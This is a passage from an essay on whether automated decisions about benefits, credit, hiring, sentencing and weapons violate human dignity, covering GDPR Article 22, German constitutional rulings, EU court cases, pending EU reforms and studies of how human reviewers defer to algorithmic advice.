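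However, the committee's reason concerns the duty of those who judge more than any claim of the people they judge. The rule is also narrower than the reason. It covers software like COMPAS, which describes what kind of person an offender is, but it would not cover a program that looked up the published penalty for a burglary without describing the burglar's personality. The bill came closest to dignity in its opening article, which in the French Senate's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977) forbids computing to harm "human identity", human rights, private life or freedoms.

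### Article 15 and Article 22

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give everyone a legal right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. The right applied only if the decision had legal effects or significantly affected the person. The EU took the idea from France but dropped the stricter French rule for courts.

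Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, complains that there is little evidence of why the drafters included Article 15. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers one scholar's explanation, that automation might reduce people's role in important decisions, and calls it a tautology. But Celeste and De Gregorio quote a fuller explanation from the European Commission, given for its original proposal in 1990. The Commission wanted to protect a person's interest in "participating in the making of decisions which are of importance to him". Powerful institutions were compiling extensive profiles of people, and the Commission feared that a person would lose the ability to influence these institutions if they based their decisions on his "data shadow" alone.

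The Commission was mainly worried about power, although its phrase "data shadow" sounds like Heyns's object argument. Its explanation supports a right to be heard, but it supports a right to a human decision only if machines cannot take in what people tell them. Machines could hardly do this in 1990, but language models can.

The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Profiling is only an example here, whereas Article 15 of the directive required the processing to evaluate something personal. As worded, the newer right therefore also covers software that refuses a benefit by applying a simple rule, without assessing what the claimant is like. This brings it closer to the Kantian objection, which concerns the absence of a human decision-maker, whether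 or not the software profiles anyone.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives no reason for the right to a human decision. Elsewhere the GDPR says that data processing should "serve mankind", but accurate automated decisions might do that well. In 2018 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, revised its data protection convention, adding a right much like Article 22 and a new preamble that refers to human dignity.

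Celeste and De Gregorio argue that the right has always been based on dignity, together with the rule of law and due process. They concede that such principles are often implied, "even unconscious". Unconscious motives are hard to check, though there is some evidence for this one. They begin with a line from the constitution of Bremen, a German state, which ranks the human being above technology and machines. De Groot (2019), in *AI-infused decisions*, connects European pessimism about automation with the Second World War, when new administrative methods made it easier to treat people as less than human. Lawmakers who remembered this might well have thought about dignity without using the word.

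### Mere objects

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. The Federal Constitutional Court takes this to mean that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. The jurist Günter Dürig gave this doctrine its best-known form in the 1950s, and it owes a lot to Kant. According to the Court, public authorities violate human dignity if they treat someone in a way that calls into question whether he is a conscious subject or has legal rights. Whether they have done so depends on the case.

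The Court applied the doctrine to data after a woman in Bavaria refused to take part in the microcensus, a compulsory survey of 1 per cent of the population. Some of the 60 questions were about holidays, including who in the household had been away for five days or more, where they went, how they travelled and what kind of place they stayed in. The authorities fined her 100 marks, and a local court asked the Constitutional Court whether the state could make people answer the holiday questions.

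In its *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969), the Federal Constitutional Court wrote that treating a person as a "mere object of the state" would violate human dignity. The state would do this if it claimed the power to forcibly register and catalogue someone's entire personality, even for anonymous statistics. The English translation says this would treat the person as a "commodity", but the German word is *Sache*, a thing, which Kant contrasts with a person. The court added that a modern state must respect limits to administrative "depersonalisation".

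Although the ruling is famous for what it would have forbidden, the judges upheld the questions, and the woman still had to say where she had been on holiday. They reasoned that holidays are part of how people behave in the outside world, not of their most intimate life, and that the statisticians would separate the answers from people's names.

The case was not about automated decisions, because nobody was going to decide anything about her based on her answers. She also thought that the state wanted to know too much about her, which is nearly the opposite of the objection to benefit software, that nobody has looked closely enough at the claimant.

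The Federal Constitutional Court (1983) returned to the subject in a case about a full census. It attributed the public's alarm partly to advances in automatic data processing since the microcensus. As Celeste and De Gregorio explain, the Court struck down rules that let authorities exchange census data, and it derived a right to control one's personal information partly from dignity. The Court did not rule on decisions made by computer.

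### The hijacked aircraft

In 2003 a man hijacked a small aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. In response to this and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed a law that let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if somebody was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Only the defence minister, or a minister standing in, could give the order. Six frequent flyers challenged the law.

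The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared this power void for two reasons. The federal parliament had no authority to let the armed forces use military weapons in such an emergency, which alone was enough to strike down the whole provision. The Court also held that shooting down an aircraft with innocent people on board would violate the right to life in conjunction with human dignity, because the state would be treating the crew and passengers as "mere objects in its rescue operation to protect others". The judges cited their ruling on the holiday questions, among other decisions, in support of this doctrine.

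The Court held that it made no difference that the passengers might die within minutes anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long somebody has left to live. The judges called the idea that people consent to this risk when they board a plane "an entirely preposterous fiction". The state's duty to protect people on the ground did not change the ruling, because the state may perform that duty only by constitutional means.

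The Court held, however, that shooting down an aircraft with only attackers on board would not violate their dignity, because the state would be treating them as subjects by holding them responsible for what they had chosen to do. They could also save themselves at any time by giving up their plan.

The judges wrote that the state would kill the passengers "as a means to save others". The example of the usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child casts doubt on this. The minister has no use for the passengers and would much prefer the plane to be empty, so they are, like the spectator, an obstacle rather than a means. The Court's stronger objection is that the state denies the passengers' value as human beings by deciding, without them, whether they will live.

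A human would have made the decision in this case, and that is its most important fact for the debate about machines. Even if a minister had agonised over every passenger before giving the order, the order would still have violated their dignity. So a human decision does not guarantee respect. The Court had no reason to consider the separate question of whether respect requires a human decision.

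The passage about attackers concerns people whom the state may kill, but it seems to give opponents of autonomous weapons little support. If a program warned the attackers, then fired warning shots, and brought the plane down only if they flew on, they would have the same chances to turn back as if the minister were deciding. An objector could reply that a program cannot hold anybody responsible, but that is a premise of the argument from blame, and the judges neither stated nor needed it. The case also concerned the use of force outside war.

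The two rulings are still the most direct link between the debates about data and about killing, because the same court applied the same doctrine in a case about a questionnaire and in one about a missile. But the right to a human decision came from France, not from this doctrine. To derive it from the German cases, one would have to show that the state makes a person a mere object whenever no human weighs his case, which is premise 2 of the simple argument.

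### Does dignity justify the right?

According to Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, Europeans developed a right to have a human take part in the decision to protect the dignity of the person concerned. American law, by contrast, encouraged full automation to establish and celebrate the fairness and objectivity of computers.

This is good evidence about what automation has meant to Europeans, so it supports the message argument, at least there. It is weaker evidence that automation actually violates dignity, because Americans have as much dignity as Europeans and American lawmakers came to nearly the opposite conclusion.

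Huq asks what could justify a right to a human decision, not where the right came from. He considers decisions by governments and concludes that none of the grounds he examines supports a general right. He distrusts the word "dignity" unless a fuller theory gives it content, and mentions a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five different senses. He also denies that dignity is a reason to prefer human decision-makers. An official is a powerful stranger who examines a claimant's failings, perhaps in public, and may simply dislike her, whereas a machine does none of this.

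He adds that human review often makes decisions less accurate. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. When probation officers overrode risk scores, their predictions usually got worse. Huq argues that a right of appeal would help people like Catherine Taylor, whose housing application failed because of other women's criminal charges, but that people whom the computer had correctly refused would appeal as well, and some of them would win. So he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the government would have to avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's normal performance standards, and the system would have to meet due process, privacy and equality requirements.

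Huq's point about humiliation, like Wolff's, is no objection to a right that claimants can waive. His argument from accuracy has a larger gap. Huq writes that we should care about the overall mix of wrongful decisions, not about one person's case. A Kantian would say that Taylor could object to exactly this. She asked somebody to look at her application, and telling her that the system will make fewer mistakes next year does not answer her. Huq comes close to admitting this in a footnote. The legal scholar T. R. S. Allan holds that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance only if it lets them take part as morally responsible equals. Huq does not find this compelling, but he grants that he has no complete reply. He can still point out that every mistake a human reviewer adds also wrongs somebody with dignity. That may justify limiting the right, but it does not show that Taylor had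 no claim.

Huq also rules out more automated decisions than his conclusion suggests. He thinks that machines should not make decisions with an ethical element, at least until people can "settle morals by machine", and he suggests that machines may be unfit to allocate blame. So he would let a program predict whether the burglar will reoffend, but apparently not decide what the burglar deserves. In 2020 this limit could seem technical, because the software he had in mind only made predictions. Language models can now produce long arguments about moral questions. If he would still keep them from sentencing people, he needs a reason that doesn't depend on what machines can do, and dignity is an obvious candidate.

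In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026), a law professor at Oxford, examines the reasons people have given for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to involve humans before, after and above the automated process, not only within it. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* quotes him as saying that a human in the loop "might be a good start" but often will not work, partly because it does not necessarily prevent bias or error.

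There is plenty of evidence that the right has done little. Huq reports that neither the French law nor Article 15 seems to have had much practical effect, and that only one German decision appears to have touched on Article 15. But a right that hardly anyone enforces will have little effect whatever its basis, so this evidence doesn't show that the right has nothing to do with dignity. The same would be true of the right to a fair trial if courts routinely ignored it. The right to a human decision has also worked at least once, for three of the Uber drivers in Amsterdam, and the court did not need to find them innocent of fraud.

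Adams-Prassl's alternatives may well do more than Article 22 to prevent errors and restrain powerful employers. But for dignity, it matters what role humans play in the process. People who design or supervise a system can think carefully about drivers in general, but they will never hear from the driver who lent his phone to his brother. Only someone who takes up his case, before the decision or on appeal, can hear from him.

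## What does the law on automated decisions require today, and whom does it leave out?

The driver who lent his phone to his brother wants somebody to hear his side. Article 22 of the GDPR determines how far European law entitles him to that. It bans some automated decisions and allows others, often providing for human involvement only after the decision.

### Article 22 step by step

An organisation may make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects only under one of these exceptions:

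- It is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. This intervention comes after the decision, and only if the person asks for it. Article 22 requires a human to make the decision itself only where no exception applies.

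An organisation can't avoid the rule by having a clerk click "confirm". Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in February 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. This requirement is close to the Kantian premise that somebody must weigh the case, and Uber lost to three of the four drivers in Amsterdam on roughly this point.

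Article 22 also covers decisions that benefit people. Austria's automatic family allowance has legal effects on parents, so the state needs a law that authorises it.

### A refused benefit and a rejected application

Suppose the office that refused the disability claim is in an EU country. The refusal is a decision made by software alone, and the guidelines list the denial of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect, so the office needs an exception. It has no contract with the claimant. Consent is unlikely to work, because the GDPR's preamble says people can rarely consent freely to a public authority's requests, and a woman with no other income can hardly refuse. The remaining exception is a statute authorizing the decision, which must also serve a substantial public interest because her claim involves health data.

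National laws differ. Since 2017, German authorities have generally been able to fully automate a decision only where a law allows it and the rules leave no discretion or room for judgment. Social security offices have more freedom and may automate a decision unless something about the case calls for an official, but they must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss. Both rules resemble the discretion part of the test that combines stakes and discretion.

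Article 22 of the GDPR explicitly guarantees human intervention only where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent. Where a statute authorises the decision, Article 22 requires "suitable measures" without listing any. A benefits claimant's right to human intervention may therefore depend on national law, while a loan applicant has that right under the GDPR itself. The claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal, but that may take months, and she needs money to live on while she waits.

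The law covers the rejected job applicant, even though her Kantian complaint is weaker than the burglar's or the claimant's. She loses no legal right, because she had no right to the job. But the guidelines count decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity as similarly significant, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

Her would-be employer might argue that it needs automated screening to offer anyone a contract. Under the guidelines, a business that receives tens of thousands of applications can make this argument, but it is much less convincing for one that receives 300. The employer could ask for her consent instead, but an applicant who expects to be passed over if she refuses has not consented freely. If an exception does apply, she can ask for a human to intervene after the rejection. The employer has to tell her that it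 uses automated decisions, though it can do so in a privacy notice that few applicants read.

### Who decides when a company buys a score?

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, which makes it unclear who has made the decision. In Germany, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions.

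On that view, nobody could have given the applicant a proper answer, because the lender made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had worked out the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, had made no decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The Court of Justice also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

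A Kantian should welcome the ruling, because under it what matters is whether anyone really considered the applicant, not just whether a bank employee was involved. Workday defends itself much as SCHUFA did, and the same reasoning might apply to it if its software scored applicants and employers in the EU rejected nearly everyone with a low score.

The Court returned to credit scores on 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found the customer's finances too weak. The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, but it may be sufficient to show how far different data would have changed the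 result, for example that the customer would have passed with a higher income. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

Such an explanation helps a customer find mistakes, but a computer could produce it without anyone having thought about the customer. The decisions in these disputes can also be minor. This case concerned a €10 phone contract, and few Kantians would call losing it a grave harm.

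### Changes under way

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates the package to 19 November 2025. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

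The new wording of the right might change little, since the Court already treats Article 22 as a ban with exceptions. The change to the contract exception matters more, because a company currently has trouble claiming that it needs software for a job its staff could do.

Member states at first resisted the proposal to weaken Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* in March 2026 that their first draft left it out. Part of the proposal had returned by April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise that kept Article 22 as a right with limited exceptions. Under its preamble, however, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if the decision could also be made without automation.

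The existing Article 22 still applies because the European Parliament was still discussing the Digital Omnibus in mid-November. In June, two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and talks can start once Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

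*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including that of the four dismissed Uber drivers. According to the study, Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection even though its staff could have made the decisions. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, keeps the rights to human intervention, to a hearing and to contest the decision, but a driver would be exercising them after his account had been closed.

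Britain has gone further in this direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the part on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically on almost any of the usual legal grounds, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old ban, with its exceptions, still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so it protects the disability claimant but usually not the job applicant.

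The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead classes many AI systems as high-risk, including ones used for hiring, dismissal, public benefits, credit scoring, policing and helping judges. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use them must appoint overseers with the training and authority to override them. People can also demand an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them. But the Act gives nobody a right to a human decision, because an overseer can watch a screening system for faults without reading any particular application.

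These oversight duties were due to start in August 2026. In June, the European Parliament approved amendments that postpone them to December 2027 for most of the uses listed above (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council planned to approve the amendments on 29 June.

### How the legal right differs from the Kantian objection

The table compares Article 22 as it stands with the simple version of the Kantian objection.

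| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Kantian objection |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether welcome or unwelcome | A grave harm that people inflict without anyone weighing the case |
| When must a human act? | Before the decision if no exception applies; otherwise usually afterwards, on request | Before a killing; for harms that officials can undo, perhaps afterwards |
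| Can the person waive it? | Yes, by explicit consent | Disputed |
| Does accuracy matter? | Not to whether the right applies | No |

A company cannot escape Article 22 by proving that its software makes fewer mistakes than its staff. This is the best sign that the right protects something besides correct results, but it is not conclusive, because lawmakers often try to prevent errors with simple rules that also apply where no error would occur. For example, drivers must stop at a red light even on an empty road, though the rule exists to prevent accidents.

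The largest difference is that a company relying on a contract or consent can satisfy Article 22 by letting a human reopen the case after the decision. That may be enough for a refused loan, but not for a killing. Even where later review is possible, its value depends on how seriously the reviewer takes it.

### Consent and dignity

Some lawyers think that nobody can consent to a violation of dignity. In the early 1990s, nightclubs in France staged shows in which customers threw a man with dwarfism, who wore protective padding, onto a mattress. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of these shows. The man, Manuel Wackenheim, objected that he had agreed to the work and needed the money. France's highest administrative court upheld the ban in 1995, finding that the show violated human dignity. Lawmakers let people consent to automated decisions, so they probably did not think of those decisions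 in the same way.

But consent often makes the difference between respecting people's dignity and violating it. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against her will treats her as an object, whereas the same operation with her consent is ordinary medicine. Likewise, it would be perverse to defend a benefit claimant's dignity by forcing a human assessor on her when she prefers the computer.

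The exception for consent does not fit the object argument if being processed as data is degrading in itself. It fits better with the idea that people have a claim to somebody's attention, which they may waive. Similarly, an accused person can give up the right to a trial by pleading guilty, but this doesn't show that trials have nothing to do with dignity.

The exceptions for contracts and statutes are harder to defend on these grounds. A claimant whose parliament authorises automated refusals has not waived anything. A driver who accepts Uber's terms has agreed to a contract, but he may not have agreed to let software end it. If Article 22 protects dignity, these exceptions let a legislature or a company set that protection aside for its own convenience. The Digital Omnibus would make this easier for companies.

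### Police, spies and armies

The GDPR does not apply to police work or criminal justice. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, explains that a separate directive, 2016/680, governs data that authorities use to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes or carry out criminal penalties. Article 11 of that directive requires member states to ban decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A law may authorise exceptions if it gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

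In some ways this rule is closer to the Kantian objection than Article 22 is. It has no exception for contracts or consent, which makes sense because a suspect in a police cell can't bargain freely. Its reference to "adverse" legal effects also leaves room for automatic decisions in people's favour. But a state could still authorise automated sentencing under this article, provided the burglar could ask for a human to intervene. Other laws would probably prevent that, including the right to a fair trial before an independent tribunal.

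The GDPR and the AI Act apply even less to security services and armies. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the GDPR does not cover it. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither law therefore prohibits an army from letting software choose whom to kill.

| Person | Main source of protection | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
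| Loan or job applicant | Article 22 of the GDPR | A ban with exceptions; a human on request where the company relies on a contract or consent |
| Benefit claimant | Article 22 and the statute that authorises the system | A ban with exceptions; the statute determines the safeguards |
| Suspect or burglar | Article 11 of Directive 2016/680 | A ban unless a law authorises the decision; then at least a right to human intervention |
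| Person on a security service's watch list | National law | Varies between countries |
| Soldier targeted by an autonomous weapon | The laws of war | No express right to a human decision |

So someone denied a bank loan may have a right that a soldier lacks when a weapon selects him. This will seem backwards to anyone who thinks graver harms create stronger claims. The gap reflects the limits of the EU's powers. European lawmakers wrote data protection law for offices and businesses without weighing the two cases against each other, and the EU has no general power to tell its members how to fight. We therefore can't infer from the gap that lawmakers think killing by machine is acceptable.

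Data protection law can also cover national security. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 gives people a version of the right against the intelligence services, although ministers can exempt the services from it to protect national security.

### An emerging human right?

In *From digital rights to international human rights*, a post from December 2023, Shany argues that the right to a human decision is becoming a human right. Such a right would not depend on which office holds someone's data. For Shany, human rights differ from ordinary legal rights in three ways. They belong to everybody, nobody can lose them through status or conduct, and they oblige states to protect people from companies as well as from officials. States may still limit most human rights to protect other people's rights or important public interests.

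Shany's evidence is mainly the spread of similar laws. China's 2021 law on personal information lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and reject it if no human took part. Several American states have included a version of the right in consumer law. An African Union convention with its own version came into force in June 2023 after 15 states had adopted it. Portugal, Spain and Italy have included the idea in non-binding charters of digital rights. Shany also finds that lawmakers defend the right for the same kinds of reasons as other human rights, including dignity, equality and people's ability to take part in decisions about themselves.

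Shany admits that these laws differ over which decisions they cover and how much a human must do. Some ban automated decisions, some let people opt out, and some allow only an appeal. The Council of Europe's revised data protection convention is vaguer still. It protects a person from significant automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A government might claim to meet this requirement by having a language model read and answer objections. Agreement among states on the name of a right means little if they disagree on whether it requires a human to decide.

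Shany also concedes that lawmakers seldom claim broad international support for the right, but expects this to change as more countries adopt it. Since 2023, however, Britain has replaced its general ban with safeguards that apply after a decision is made, and EU governments have considered loosening theirs.

This argument is weaker when applied to people whom armies target, because most of the laws Shany counts concern data protection or consumers. Those laws are evidence that states accept a right against banks, employers and welfare offices, but much weaker evidence that they accept one against their own armed forces. A human right would have to belong to enemy soldiers as well as to borrowers, and few governments have agreed to that.

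### Armed police

Such a right might first apply to weapons in policing. At least 129 countries support negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, whose proposed treaty would also bind the police. Unlike Article 22, the treaty would require human control before or during the weapon's use and would not let the person facing the weapon waive that protection.

The case for having a human decide is also stronger in policing than in war, where soldiers may attack people because of the side they are on. Police may use force only if it is necessary and proportionate, and as Human Rights Watch explains, they may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life or prevent serious injury. An officer therefore has to judge what this person is doing and whether anything short of shooting would work. Suppose a man stands in the street with a knife because he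 wants to die. An officer might talk to him for an hour and persuade him to put it down. His life is at stake and something about him could change the result, so he easily passes the combined test.

Human Rights Watch's arguments about policing mostly concern mistakes. It argues that a machine would miss cues in someone's tone of voice or expression and would be bad at calming people down. It adds that people might not know how to behave when a machine confronts them, so the machine might mistake their fear for a threat. Better machines could solve some of these problems, and a language model might talk patiently to the man with the knife. Human Rights Watch says the problem of dignity would remain even then. This is the Kantian objection, which human rights law does not yet clearly include.

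States are negotiating in Geneva under a convention on armed conflict, so an agreement might still not cover police who use the same weapon at home.

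## Would a human reviewer, or a machine that gives reasons, meet the objection?

The obvious answer to the Kantian objection is to put a person back into the process. Armies, governments and employers mostly do this by keeping the machine and adding someone who can overrule it. A newer possibility is to do without that person and use a machine that lets people make their case, takes it into account and explains its decision.

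### Pressing the button

Adding a human may achieve very little. Asaro imagines an operator at a screen who must verify a stream of targets and press a button to authorise each attack. An operator who is badly trained, rushed or short of information "may be no better than an automaton". Asaro therefore wants the human to have adequate training, information and time to deliberate, and to answer for the result.

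Defenders of autonomous weapons could also use this example. If a harassed operator decides no better than a machine, it is hard to see what anyone loses when a machine replaces him. Asaro replies that we shouldn't accept that standard just because we can make people decide as badly as machines. He also thinks it is wrong to design a system whose operators cannot decide responsibly, so part of the blame falls on whoever set the operator's pace.

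The same can happen in an office. A caseworker who has to clear 160 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each. She can check that the form is complete, but she can't ring a claimant to ask why he missed a medical appointment. A judge who receives a suggested sentence is usually better placed, because she has heard the case and a lawyer can argue with her about the figure.

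People may defer to a machine even when they have time. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a program that supports caseworkers. Citizens can read in a public register of algorithms that Avola decides nothing automatically and that caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers and their managers may believe that the program simply applies the law, and so see no reason to question it.

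### What reviewers do with machine advice

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so an agency can get round them by adding a person with only a nominal role. Others require that officials be free to overrule the machine. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that officials must also understand the system and consider other information.

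Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. They tend to defer to automated advice, a habit known as automation bias, and in some studies it persisted after training and explicit instructions to check. London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When people overrule an algorithm, they typically make the decision worse.

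Green also finds a dilemma in the *Loomis* ruling, which let judges consider risk scores as long as the scores do not determine the sentence. A score that never changes a sentence is useless, but scores have to influence sentences to improve them.

Research on judges is less discouraging, at least about deference. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At 1,891 hearings, judges decided whether an arrested person had to deposit money to be released. In about half of the hearings, they saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The counts in the study give the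 following rates.

| | Judges demanded money without seeing the recommendation | Judges demanded money after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was to demand money | 43% of hearings | 52% of hearings |
| Recommendation was not to demand money | 15% of hearings | 11% of hearings |

Judges agreed with the recommendation 69.9 per cent of the time when they had not seen it and 75.5 per cent when they had. Seeing it did not make them more accurate. Green reports that some official guidance does not count someone who agrees too often as a reviewer, but these figures suggest that this is a poor test, because most of the agreement would have occurred without the recommendation.

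It also matters why a judge follows advice. The economist Albright compared bail cases in which judges received algorithmic recommendations with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, apparently because judges would be blamed less for mistakes. Those defendants benefited, but a judge who releases a man because she can blame the computer if he reoffends is not thinking mainly about him.

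In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled its advice, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat it on accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, which does not predict misconduct particularly well.

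Sentencing judges have a mixed record too. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but also systematically departed from the recommendations. They were more lenient to some groups, such as younger offenders, and harsher to black offenders. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment, and their influence faded over time.

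The evidence about employers and banks is more worrying. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, some had advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed the two programs equally often. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough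 to prevent discrimination.

An American experiment helps to explain why. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated language models. The candidates were equally qualified men of different races. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the AI was severely biased, they followed it about 90 per cent of the time, HR Dive reports. Since the candidates were equally good, no single suggestion was clearly wrong, and the bias showed only across many choices. A conscientious reviewer who looks at one file at a time could miss it.

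Laboratory studies may exaggerate how much people defer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the other participants were online workers who had little reason to check anything.

Most of this research measures accuracy or bias, whereas the Kantian objection is about consideration. A judge who studies a defendant's file for an hour has considered him even if she decides wrongly, unlike one who signs the right decision without reading it. So human review can still respect people even though studies find that most judges overrule algorithms badly. Respecting people in this way can also harm them, since some defendants will wait in jail because a judge trusted her own hunch.

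### What a reviewer would have to do

The versions of the objection ask different things of a reviewer, so someone who satisfies one version may fail another.

| Version | What the reviewer must do | Who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Object argument | Treat the person as more than the data in the system | An official who sees only the score and the data behind it |
| Interpersonal argument | Know whose case it is and direct the decision at that person | An operator who approves a batch of targets at once |
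| Right-reasons argument | Understand the moral reasons and act on them | A judge who follows advice to protect herself from blame |
| Message argument | Take part in a way that people recognise as respectful | A reviewer whom nobody knows about |
| Mercy argument | Be free to do less harm than the rules allow | A caseworker who would be in trouble for overruling the system |

The message argument is the easiest to meet, because a judge's signature may be enough. Nobody can check a reviewer's motives from her decisions alone, so the right-reasons argument may be the hardest.

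Institutions can still make it harder to approve decisions without thinking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways, such as asking reviewers to form their own view before they see the machine's answer, keeping their workload manageable and auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed. It also suggests that reviewers write down a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. In many offices, if only by habit, caseworkers have to explain themselves only when they overrule the system, which gives them an incentive to agree with it. Asking for a reason in both cases at least removes that incentive.

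These measures all concern the reviewer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that we should also ask whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. This seems right for the burglar and the benefit claimant. A caseworker could spend an hour on a woman's file and reason well about it without discovering that the doctor's letter in it was about someone else.

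### Is review on request enough?

An official who reviews a case only when somebody asks can concentrate on people who believe something has gone wrong. This would save a lot of time and let people who prefer the machine's decision keep it. If people can waive the right to a human decision, those who don't ask may seem to have waived it.

Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack both the knowledge and the means to use the right. A person's silence waives the right only if she knows about the decision, knows she can ask, and can ask without much trouble or risk. The Michigan workers whose questionnaires went to abandoned online accounts therefore did not waive it by staying silent.

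Whether review on request is enough also depends on what happens while people wait for it. A rejected job applicant loses little if a recruiter looks at her application a week later, provided the job is still open. A claimant whose payments have stopped cannot wait so easily, but the office could keep paying her until the review is over. For the burglar, review would be enough only if it came before he went to prison, and in that case the court might as well hold an ordinary hearing.

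Human review on request can meet the objection where people can easily ask for it and officials can undo the harm. Where the harm is grave and begins at once, a human should consider the case before the decision takes effect, unless the person affected chooses otherwise.

### Machines that can hold a conversation

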